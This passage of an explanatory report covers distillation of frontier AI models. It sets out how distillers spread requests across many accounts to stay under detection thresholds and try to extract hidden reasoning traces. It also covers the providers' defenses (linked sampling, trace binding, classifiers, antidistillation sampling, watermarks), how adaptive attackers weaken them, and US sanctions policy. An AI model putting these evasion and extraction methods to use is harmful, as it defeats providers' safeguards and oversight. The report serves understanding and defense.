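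Resellers create the opposite problem by diluting the evidence. If only two of an account's 100 requests are for distillation, the account sets off about two alarms and stays under a threshold of five. The provider can still detect the operation if it can connect the accounts, because a network of 1,000 such accounts would set off about 1,900 alarms, compared with about 100 for 1,000 honest accounts.

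But banning the whole network cuts off everyone who used the reseller for something else. The provider also has to be right about which accounts are linked. Students at the same university may share an internet address, so a provider that relied on the address alone could treat thousands of strangers as one customer.

### Research on detectors and linked answers

Academic work on detecting model copying began before chatbots were a commercial product. In 2019, Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, which detects attempts to copy a model, such as an image classifier, by querying it. PRADA measures how far each new query is from the same customer's earlier ones. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when they don't, which tends to happen when someone generates artificial queries to explore the model.

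*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors from 2025. QUEEN tracks how sensitive a customer's queries are and starts distorting the model's output once they pass a threshold. D-ADD compares the distribution of each account's queries with that of a normal account. Like the earlier method, both rely on each account's own history, so a distiller with hundreds of accounts can keep each one below the threshold.

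Diao and colleagues propose a way to make extra accounts less useful without having to detect them. A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible next tokens, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Normally it draws new random numbers for every request, but under their method the provider calculates them from the topic of the request and the number of times the account has already asked about that topic.

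A customer with one account notices no difference, because each of its requests still gets different random numbers. But if 50 accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, they all get the same random numbers, so their answers tend to resemble each other. The distiller pays for 50 answers but learns less than it would from 50 independent ones.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the model generates content without any prompt. Suppose a distiller has K accounts and makes T requests from each. It would normally get K × T independent samples, but under the method every account gets the same sequence, so only T samples are distinct. The gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data is usually proportional to 1/√(KT), but here it is proportional to 1/√T. This makes the gap larger by a factor of √K, which would be about 158 for 25,000 accounts.

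The loss is smaller with real prompts and depends on how varied the questions are. Diao and colleagues tested the method by distilling a large Qwen model into three small models. The small models did worse on mathematics and coding tests when their training answers were linked in this way.

A distiller could try to defeat the method by giving each account its own topic. If only one account asks about quadratic equations, the answers it receives are all independent. But the distiller would have to guess how the provider separates topics, and an account that asks only about quadratic equations for six weeks is easier to notice. The method would therefore be more useful alongside monitoring than in place of it.

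### Sharing information between companies

A lab can also divide its work among several providers, so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Anthropic says Zhipu used another American lab's leading model to solve cybersecurity challenges and mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions.

Cloud companies and vendors that offer many models through one service hold other parts of the evidence. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* explains that Anthropic manages the limits for customers who subscribe to its Claude Platform through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic can therefore see how much these customers use, but Amazon may know more about who pays. A vendor that removes user information before passing on requests may be the only company able to tell that 40 apparent customers are the same one.

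Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The US agencies want more of this sharing between organizations, which Caixin Global (2026) lists as one of their three main recommendations, along with better detection and changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive. But SecureWorld points out that competing labs have no established mechanism for sharing at the scale the agencies want, and that the agencies' advisory doesn't specify who should organize it or what legal protection participants would have. Legitimate vendors might cooperate to keep their access to the models, but transfer stations have no reason to, since they make their money from customers the providers refuse.

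Sharing requests also creates a privacy problem. In the traffic from Xiaomi, Anthropic found names, contact details and company data belonging to hundreds of people, who did not know that their conversations had reached Claude. If Anthropic sent those requests to other labs as evidence, it would expose their data again. Companies could instead exchange codes calculated from payment details, which would let them check whether two accounts used the same card without revealing the number. This works less well for prompts, because changing a single word produces a different code.

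Customer information is also commercially sensitive, because a rival could learn from a list of suspicious accounts who buys from a provider and how much they use. In its June letter to senators, Anthropic asked Congress to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs could share information about distillation, according to RANE (2026). Anthropic was already sharing some information by then, so the request suggests that it saw legal risk in sharing more.

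Sharing warnings between providers can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a start-up and the others ban it without checking, the start-up could lose access to every leading American model within a day. A provider can limit this risk by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate the account, then basing its decision on its own evidence. It should also find out where each warning came from, because three labs repeating the same report count as only one piece of evidence.

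## Withholding reasoning and altering answers

A distiller that gets past identity checks and rate limits can still collect only what the API returns. Providers can therefore protect a model by returning less, and they most want to withhold its reasoning traces. They can also alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them, but this has worked poorly in experiments.

### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

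Suppose a teacher model solves a hard mathematics problem and the answer is 42. A student model trained on the answer alone gets only one or two tokens, which won't help it with the next problem. The reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens. It shows how the teacher broke the problem down, which approach it tried first, how it detected that the approach had failed and how it checked the result. A student trained to predict all of those tokens learns from the steps as well as the answer.

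The difference is probably smaller for programming, because a finished program already contains much of the logic that solves the problem.

Distillers have tried hard to get reasoning traces. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot had turned to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning late in its distillation campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt to extract hidden reasoning that began no later than early July 2026.

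### From visible to hidden reasoning

Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read its traces. OpenAI has hidden the traces of its reasoning models since o1. Google at first showed Gemini's traces but soon hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. By then, researchers had used them in prominent early work on reasoning.

Anthropic has also moved toward withholding reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of its documentation, models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary of the reasoning by default. Newer models return no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary, which a separate model writes. No setting returns the raw trace. Preventing distillation isn't the only reason to leave out the reasoning, since doing so also lets the visible answer start sooner.

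Customers do receive the full trace, but in an encrypted form that only Anthropic's servers can decrypt. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the earlier messages back with each new request. It sends the encrypted trace back too, because Claude works better when it can see its earlier reasoning and doesn't have to redo it. Distillers therefore hold large numbers of encrypted traces and have a reason to look for ways to get Claude to reveal their contents.

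### Anthropic's October 2026 defenses

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic described new defenses in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. They restrict which requests can use a reasoning trace, block attempts to extract one, and make repeated attempts more expensive.

The main restriction is "preserved thinking". Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks that a trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let Claude continue without the trace. Anthropic introduced the check because distillers commonly alter earlier parts of a conversation. It first applied the rule to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse. The rule covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released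 in November.

Anthropic also limits which models can read a trace, to keep the reasoning of advanced models away from models with weaker safeguards. For example, Opus 5.5 can't use reasoning from the more capable Fable 5.1, so a customer who switches between them mid-conversation temporarily loses that reasoning.

A third restriction ties traces to the account that produced them, or to linked accounts in the same organization. 许 reported in October that this applied to Sonnet 5.5. It now also covers Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't use its stored traces with a new one. Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says the API can ignore traces from an account that is no longer in good standing.

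The second layer of defense is Anthropic's two-stage classifier for reasoning extraction. Systems of this kind usually screen all traffic with a check that takes little compute, then examine whatever it flags more carefully. In an invented example, if the first check wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the combined false positive rate would be 0.08%, below Anthropic's figure of 0.1%. 许 writes that this is close to the standard of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to develop biological weapons.

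Finally, Anthropic now discourages repeated attempts with stricter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. It resumed these charges on September 24, but only for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise version of the claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

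This is a large reduction if the count is right, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so the total would miss a distiller that found a new method. The count also covers only reasoning, although Anthropic's summary of the post describes a fall of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". A lab that buys finished programs, new tasks or grades may have lost much less. The figure also does not separate the effect of the new safeguards from the effect of banning tens of thousands of accounts.

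### The experiment with full and summarized traces

To measure how much reasoning traces help in distillation, Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects. According to 许, a student trained on full traces solved 402 of the problems (80.4%), while one trained on summarized traces solved 359 (71.8%).

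A gap of 43 problems is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test problems. But two student models trained on identical data can also score somewhat differently, and only repeated training runs would show by how much.

许's account doesn't give the student's score before training, so the 8.6-point gap could mean that summarizing removes most of what a student gains from distillation, or only a little of it.

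| Student's score before training (invented) | Gain from summaries | Gain from full traces | Share of the gain lost to summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.8 points | 40.4 points | 21% |
| 60% | 11.8 points | 20.4 points | 42% |
| 70% | 1.8 points | 10.4 points | 83% |

The result also doesn't show what a student would learn from Claude's answers without any reasoning. Summaries are still available to any customer who asks for them, so 71.8% is roughly what a distiller could achieve without extracting anything hidden. A single coding test can't show how large the gap would be in mathematics or law. A distiller would also normally train its model further with reinforcement learning, which might narrow the gap.

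OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) provides some evidence on that last point from a similar experiment with coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), students trained on exact traces beat those trained on summaries even after a light round of reinforcement learning. A follower would probably do far more reinforcement learning, so the advantage might still shrink. Both companies have an interest in showing that hidden reasoning is worth protecting, but their results agree with each other and with what one would expect from how students learn.

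Like Anthropic's API, OpenAI's ties reasoning to the messages that came before it, but OpenAI's automatically drops the reasoning if a customer edits those messages. Classifiers also check for reasoning that leaks into the commands the model sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models.

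OpenAI's rates come from running a fixed set of attacks against two models, whereas Anthropic's 90 to 99% is an estimate of what real distillers obtained. A fixed test is easier to repeat and compare, but real distillers can change their methods once the old ones stop working.

### Rewording, wrong answers and shorter answers

Besides hiding the reasoning trace, a provider could alter the answer itself. Jiang tested nine ways of doing so in DistillGuard. The teacher, a mid-sized open model called Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off, answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general). For each trial, Jiang then altered the answers in a different way and trained a smaller Qwen model on them.

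Three of the nine defenses had another model reword the answers, from lightly to heavily. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning steps and left only the result, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The student models were then tested on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10). The last column of the table shows the average drop in the teacher's scores once the defense had altered its answers, which is how much worse the answers become for ordinary customers.

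| Defense | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Light rewording | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium rewording | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
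| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning steps removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the reasoning steps was the only defense that hurt the student much, and it did so only in mathematics. Rewording failed because the correct answers stayed correct. It also hurt customers who wanted code, because the rewording model sometimes broke the programs. Wrong answers hurt customers much more than the student. At the 30% level, customers lost almost a quarter of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, while the student lost about one point.

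Many of the smaller differences in the table are probably noise. The programming test has only 164 problems, and the best and worst students differ by just eight.

The experiment's baseline is a bigger weakness. Jiang compares each student with one trained on unaltered answers but doesn't list the student's score before distillation. If the small model already scored about 67% in mathematics, distillation taught it almost nothing and no defense could have taken much away. If it started at 60%, medium rewording removed more than half of a 7.8-point gain, even though it looks nearly useless by Jiang's measure. The table therefore shows that most defenses don't make a student much worse, but not how much of the benefit of distillation they prevent.

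Jiang says that the student trained without reasoning steps ended up worse at mathematics than the original small model, presumably because it learned to skip the working. But the teacher's accuracy in mathematics also fell, from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is puzzling because removing the steps from a finished solution shouldn't make a correct result wrong. The removal may have damaged many results as well, in which case the student learned partly from faulty data. Hiding a separate trace, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, shouldn't reduce accuracy for customers in this way, because the model still reasons in full and the customer gets the complete answer.

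### Antidistillation sampling

Rewording changes an answer after the teacher has written it. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead changes how the teacher chooses each token. It favors tokens that would do the most harm to a student that trained on them. In simplified form, the teacher draws each token x with a new probability

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · h(x))

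where p(x) is the token's ordinary probability, h(x) is the estimated harm to a student and λ sets the strength of the defense. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own as a stand-in.

In the coding example from the introduction, the teacher gave 60% to "for", 30% to "while" and 10% to everything else. Suppose "while" has a harm score of 5, all other tokens have 0, and λ is 0.1. Then "while" rises to about 41% and "for" falls to about 50%. A single change like this is harmless, since either word can begin a working loop. But over thousands of tokens, the text drifts from what the teacher would normally write, and the teacher starts making mistakes.

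Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) quantify this trade-off in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* On a set of school mathematics problems, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when the provider accepted a 20% drop in the teacher's. It worked better than making the teacher's choices more random, but few businesses would pay frontier prices for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy.

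Even this protection depends on what the tester assumes about the distiller. Most studies, including Jiang's, assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues argue that a proper test should state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has and what features the API offers. They repeated the original experiment with 5,231 questions and the same models, but let the distiller process the answers on its own computers before training. The student's accuracy was significantly higher than in the original study.

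Researchers have repeatedly proposed defenses against manipulated images and against prompts that get chatbots to misbehave, only for others to defeat them with attacks designed for that defense. A company with thousands of engineers would surely adapt to defenses against distillation too. Jiang accepts this point and treats the DistillGuard results as an upper limit on how much protection the defenses give. Libon and colleagues cite 2026 work by Allouah and colleagues, which found that antidistillation defenses were significantly less effective against a student model that adapts.

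Newer proposals include training the teacher to write text that is harder to learn from, and rewriting its traces before customers see them. According to Libon and colleagues, the original tests of these methods also assumed a distiller who doesn't adapt, so the results may overstate how well the methods work.

At least one provider, Anthropic, has tried altering the data distillers collect. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code contained a defense that adds descriptions of invented tools to some sessions without telling the user. A student model trained on records of those sessions would presumably learn about tools that don't exist. The leak also showed that Anthropic summarized the reasoning Claude wrote between tool calls.

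### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't stop a student from learning, but it may help the provider prove where the student's training data came from. In a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding text determines which part of the vocabulary the model should slightly favor for its next token. A reader won't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count how often the text follows it. If the favored part is half the vocabulary and a text of N tokens contains G favored ones, the test statistic is

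z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

Ordinary text should give a z near 0. A 1,000-token text with 600 favored tokens gives a z of 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

A student model trained on watermarked text can develop a slight preference for the same favored tokens. If it chose them only 51% of the time, 1,000 tokens would be too few to show this, but 100,000 would again give a z of 6.3. The provider could collect that much text through the student's API or by running its published weights. This evidence could be useful in court, where the provider might otherwise need training data that a Chinese lab won't hand over.

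Finding a watermark in a rival's model would not prove that the rival used the provider's API, because customers post AI answers online and the lab could have picked up the watermark there. A strong signal in an unusual skill would be more convincing than a weak one in general prose. Code is also harder to watermark, because there is often only one sensible next token and the model has little freedom to favor another.

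### What the defenses cost

In February, Anthropic promised countermeasures that wouldn't degrade the experience of legitimate customers, but by October it acknowledged some friction. Developers whose software shortens old messages, inserts reminders or changes the available tools during a conversation may have to rewrite it. If they let the API drop the affected reasoning traces instead, Claude can use significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. A developer who deletes a password from a conversation's history also has to delete all the reasoning that came after it.

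Anthropic has added features that handle common cases, and users of its own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything. The burden falls on companies that build their own software around the API, some of which compete with those products.

Account limits on traces have one benefit for customers. If someone leaks a conversation record, outsiders can't use Claude to read private information in the record's hidden reasoning.

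Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see what an autonomous agent is doing. He concedes that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong and may let an operator stop the agent before it does something destructive. A summary preserves some of this value, but it could leave out an odd sentence that would have worried an engineer. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, and it is testing short progress updates between an agent's actions.

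Customers can't check their bills against the text they see, because Anthropic charges for all of Claude's hidden reasoning even when it returns only a short summary of that reasoning or none of it. If Claude writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and returns a 500-token summary, the customer pays for 10,000 tokens and has to trust Anthropic's count.

Wrongly blocked requests are rare but matter more in long tasks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the highest that Anthropic's figure allows, a coding task of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were random. People who study how models reason would probably be blocked more often. At the earlier hypothetical price of 3 cents per request, customers would pay at most $30 for wrongly blocked requests out of every million sent, so the interruption probably hurts them more than the fee.

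Anthropic has also said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. A company with billions in sales can afford that, but Anthropic points out that a provider earns more in the short run by doing nothing to stop distillers.

A provider without such defenses may also attract the distillers others have blocked. 许 reports that Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to build similar defenses, because distillers could otherwise switch to a less protected model. A lab would lose less by switching in mathematics, which many models can teach, than in long coding tasks. With an open-weight model, it could also read the traces in full. A student might even learn more from a full trace by a slightly weaker model than from a summary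 by the best one. Anthropic's two scores don't show whether this is true, because both students learned from Opus 4.8.

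## Government action behind the terms

A provider can close accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but it can't punish a lab in Beijing that responds by opening more accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that distillation brings Chinese labs large benefits at almost no cost, and that only the US government can change this. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* similarly says that lawsuits and prosecutions over stolen trade secrets often fall short when the thieves, or the companies that profit from the theft, are beyond the reach of American courts.

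The government has tools that an API provider lacks. Intelligence agencies may be able to learn what happens inside a lab, while a provider sees only the requests it receives. Officials can name labs publicly, as three agencies did in their September 2026 advisory. The Treasury can freeze a company's property and forbid Americans to do business with it. The Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to export to it.

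The government could also require providers to check who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for companies that rent out computing power. The proposal covered services on which customers run their own software, so it probably wouldn't have applied to selling API access to a model.

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation or added one to the Entity List for it.

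### The April memorandum

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4. Asia Times quotes his charge that foreign campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". He conceded that the resulting models don't fully match the originals, though they can do about as well on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

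Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments. The government would tell AI companies what it knows about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum took effect at once, but it gives AI companies no new duties, doesn't make distillation illegal, and doesn't commit the government to punishing anyone.

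The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These warnings could matter because some resellers operate outside China, and the United States would need other governments' help to shut them down.

Helping companies coordinate may require a change in antitrust policy. Just Security wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a statement like the one they made in 2014, which told companies that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing cybersecurity information. Congress later wrote that position into law. In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to legislate without waiting for agency guidance.

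### What H.R. 8283 would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, along with bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Huizenga's bill, as introduced, would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models or supplied fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names. By day 210, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add certain offenders to the Entity List. The President could also freeze offenders' property.

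An attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. It must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. The government could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic says it has this kind of evidence.

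The clause about terms would let a company widen the definition of a national security offence by editing its terms of service. SpaceXSI, for example, forbids customers to train any AI system on Grok's answers, so a university in Toronto that used them to train a spam filter could technically count as an attacker, though the government would be very unlikely to sanction the university.

The bill protects distillation that a provider permits. It also leaves out models with published weights, so a developer could distill DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS without risk. American companies that distill a rival's closed model aren't covered either, because the bill applies only to foreigners.

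Its definition of a fraudulent account network has gaps too. It covers only foreign suppliers that help customers get around a provider's location restrictions. A reseller that opened accounts for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could argue that it had evaded only a restriction on ownership. An American reseller would fall outside the definition.

The vote on the Entity List would cover only attacks after the State Department finished its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the agencies would vote only on attacks from the last 30 days, and the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 wouldn't count. The power to freeze property does cover earlier attacks.

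FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole in chip export controls, because Chinese labs can distill American models instead of training their own. This overstates how much distillation can replace training, since a lab that distills still needs a lot of chips for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Where the legislation stands

In June, Huizenga filed an amendment that would have added his whole bill to the annual defense authorization (House Rules Committee, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The filing doesn't show that the House adopted the amendment. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version (2026, *Important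 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Neither H.R. 8283 nor the defense bill seems to have become law. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass Huizenga's bill. Two days later, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, asked Congress to finish the defense bill without provisions he thought would harm the AI chip industry.

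In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill may be easier to pass because guidance would not punish anyone.

### Threats, and sanctions for something else

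The executive branch can put a lab on the Entity List without a new law. In June 2026 it nearly listed DeepSeek. An interagency panel approved adding the company and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The proposed listing was for helping China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*), not for distillation.

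The threats became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft" and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Even a real watermark wouldn't show how a lab got the outputs. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection.

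The October sanctions had a different target. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which punishes foreigners for significant theft of trade secrets. The government had first used the law in February, against a Russian broker of stolen secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

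ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) describes the October case, in which the US government sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan, a start-up founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January a jury convicted Ding of stealing AI secrets from Google. The government also sanctioned the incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the penalties freeze the funds' property, bar American banks from lending any of them more than $10 million a year, and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

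A distiller has less reason to worry about this precedent than MiraclePlus's investors might have, because Ding took confidential files, while answers sold through an API probably aren't trade secrets. The government can impose sanctions under PAIPA without convincing a jury, but the law still requires a trade secret.

### Punishing the fraud or the technique

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the government to sanction labs for large-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself. He argues that a ban on the technique would be unenforceable because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. If American companies somehow made their models impossible to distill, they would protect two or three frontier labs but harm every other developer. He also expects a successful crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop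 it.

Fedasiuk's approach is narrower than Huizenga's bill. Suppose a Korean developer buys a million answers from OpenAI under its own name and trains a competing chatbot on them. The developer has broken a contract but has not hidden its identity, so Fedasiuk's principle would leave the matter to OpenAI's lawyers, while the bill would treat the developer as an attacker. Removing the bill's clause about terms of service would bring the two positions much closer.

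The fraud principle would also miss some of the distillation that providers dislike most. A lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never open a false account. To punish the lab, the government would have to show that the lab knew how the reseller got the conversations. Otherwise, it could punish only the reseller.

Other critics object to the wider campaign against Chinese models. Fedasiuk cites the investor Bill Gurley, who thinks licensing and containing open models would violate the free-market principles behind American innovation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Both men have commercial interests, as do Anthropic and OpenAI on the other side. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and investors like Gurley back start-ups that benefit from cheap open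 models.

Just Security favors starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions if the campaigns continue. It argues that the President should remain free not to act, because a lab has more reason to stop if the government can still withhold a penalty. This works only if labs believe the threat, and DeepSeek escaped a penalty in June, which suggests that trade diplomacy can outweigh the threat.

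Just Security also concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab, which is partly why it supports the bill's assessment.

### China's reply

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce immediately objected to the October sanctions and to a separate order that American civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" without naming any, and called on Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead.

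China has retaliated quickly before. On June 8, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Two weeks later, China restricted 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). But WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) found that China had used its main sanctions law cautiously, mostly against defense companies that sold no civilian goods there.

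OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, so Chinese sanctions would hurt them about as little as an American asset freeze hurts a lab with no American assets. To retaliate effectively, China would have to target other American companies, which might then lobby Washington to back down.

Scholars at Fudan University make a more detailed case in *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They think American labs want the state to protect their multibillion-dollar investments from cheaper competitors. They also argue that distillation can't explain DeepSeek's more efficient model designs, since a model's answers don't reveal how to build one. This is a good point about efficiency, but it leaves open how much skill DeepSeek's models gained from other models' answers.

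Their example of American hypocrisy is weaker. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and did not disclose this at first. But Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use. This was not distillation and required no false accounts.

The Fudan scholars also concede that American measures could hurt Chinese developers in the short term by making late-stage training more expensive and good synthetic data scarce. They expect these developers to become more self-reliant as a result.

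### Reaching a lab with no American assets

| Tool | Effect on a lab with no American assets | Effect on lawful distillation and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Public naming | May put off foreign customers and partners | Small, unless the list includes developers that only broke a contract |
| Asset freeze and ban on dealings | Nothing to freeze, but the lab loses American suppliers and most dollar payments | Americans could no longer pay the lab for licences or services |
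| Entity List | Harder to get American chips | Published weights stay available, but the next open model may come later |
| Identity checks on API customers | Accounts become more expensive to obtain | Extra work for every honest customer, none for people who run open models themselves |

The Entity List has a poor record against distillation so far. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and Anthropic accused both of distilling Claude in September 2026. Listing a lab doesn't clearly bar American companies from selling it a model's answers, because export rules were written for goods, software and technology. Chip controls can still reach a lab anywhere, as with the rule on overseas data centres that took effect on November 19, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese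 AI model development* (2026). But these controls apply whether or not a lab distills, so they give it no reason to stop.

Financial sanctions would probably do more to close off access. American law can penalize a company for dealing with a sanctioned lab even by mistake, so a vendor that now makes money by not checking who its customers are would have a strong reason to check.

The same sanctions would cause problems for Americans who use the lab's open models. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's property, people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 could probably keep running it, though the law on this is unsettled. A business large enough to need a paid licence from Moonshot couldn't buy one. Just Security recommends exemptions and time to wind down existing arrangements, and OFAC allowed a wind-down period for some of the companies it sanctioned in October.

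None of these tools can recall published weights. If Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable, another Chinese lab can now distill Kimi K3 on its own computers without an American account, and under Huizenga's bill that wouldn't count as an attack.

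## How much a follower gains from distilled data

Account bans, hidden reasoning and sanctions are worthwhile only if distillation helps followers keep up with frontier developers. This requires that a follower can buy enough answers to matter, that training on them improves its model at many kinds of work, and that no other source of training data is nearly as good. Followers can clearly buy enough answers. There is less evidence that training on them improves a model at many kinds of work, and the claim that no other source is nearly as good is the weakest part of the argument.

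### How much text the labs could have collected

After Anthropic made its first accusations in February 2026, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of which went to MiniMax. His estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organization Epoch AI, suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens and says that about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1.

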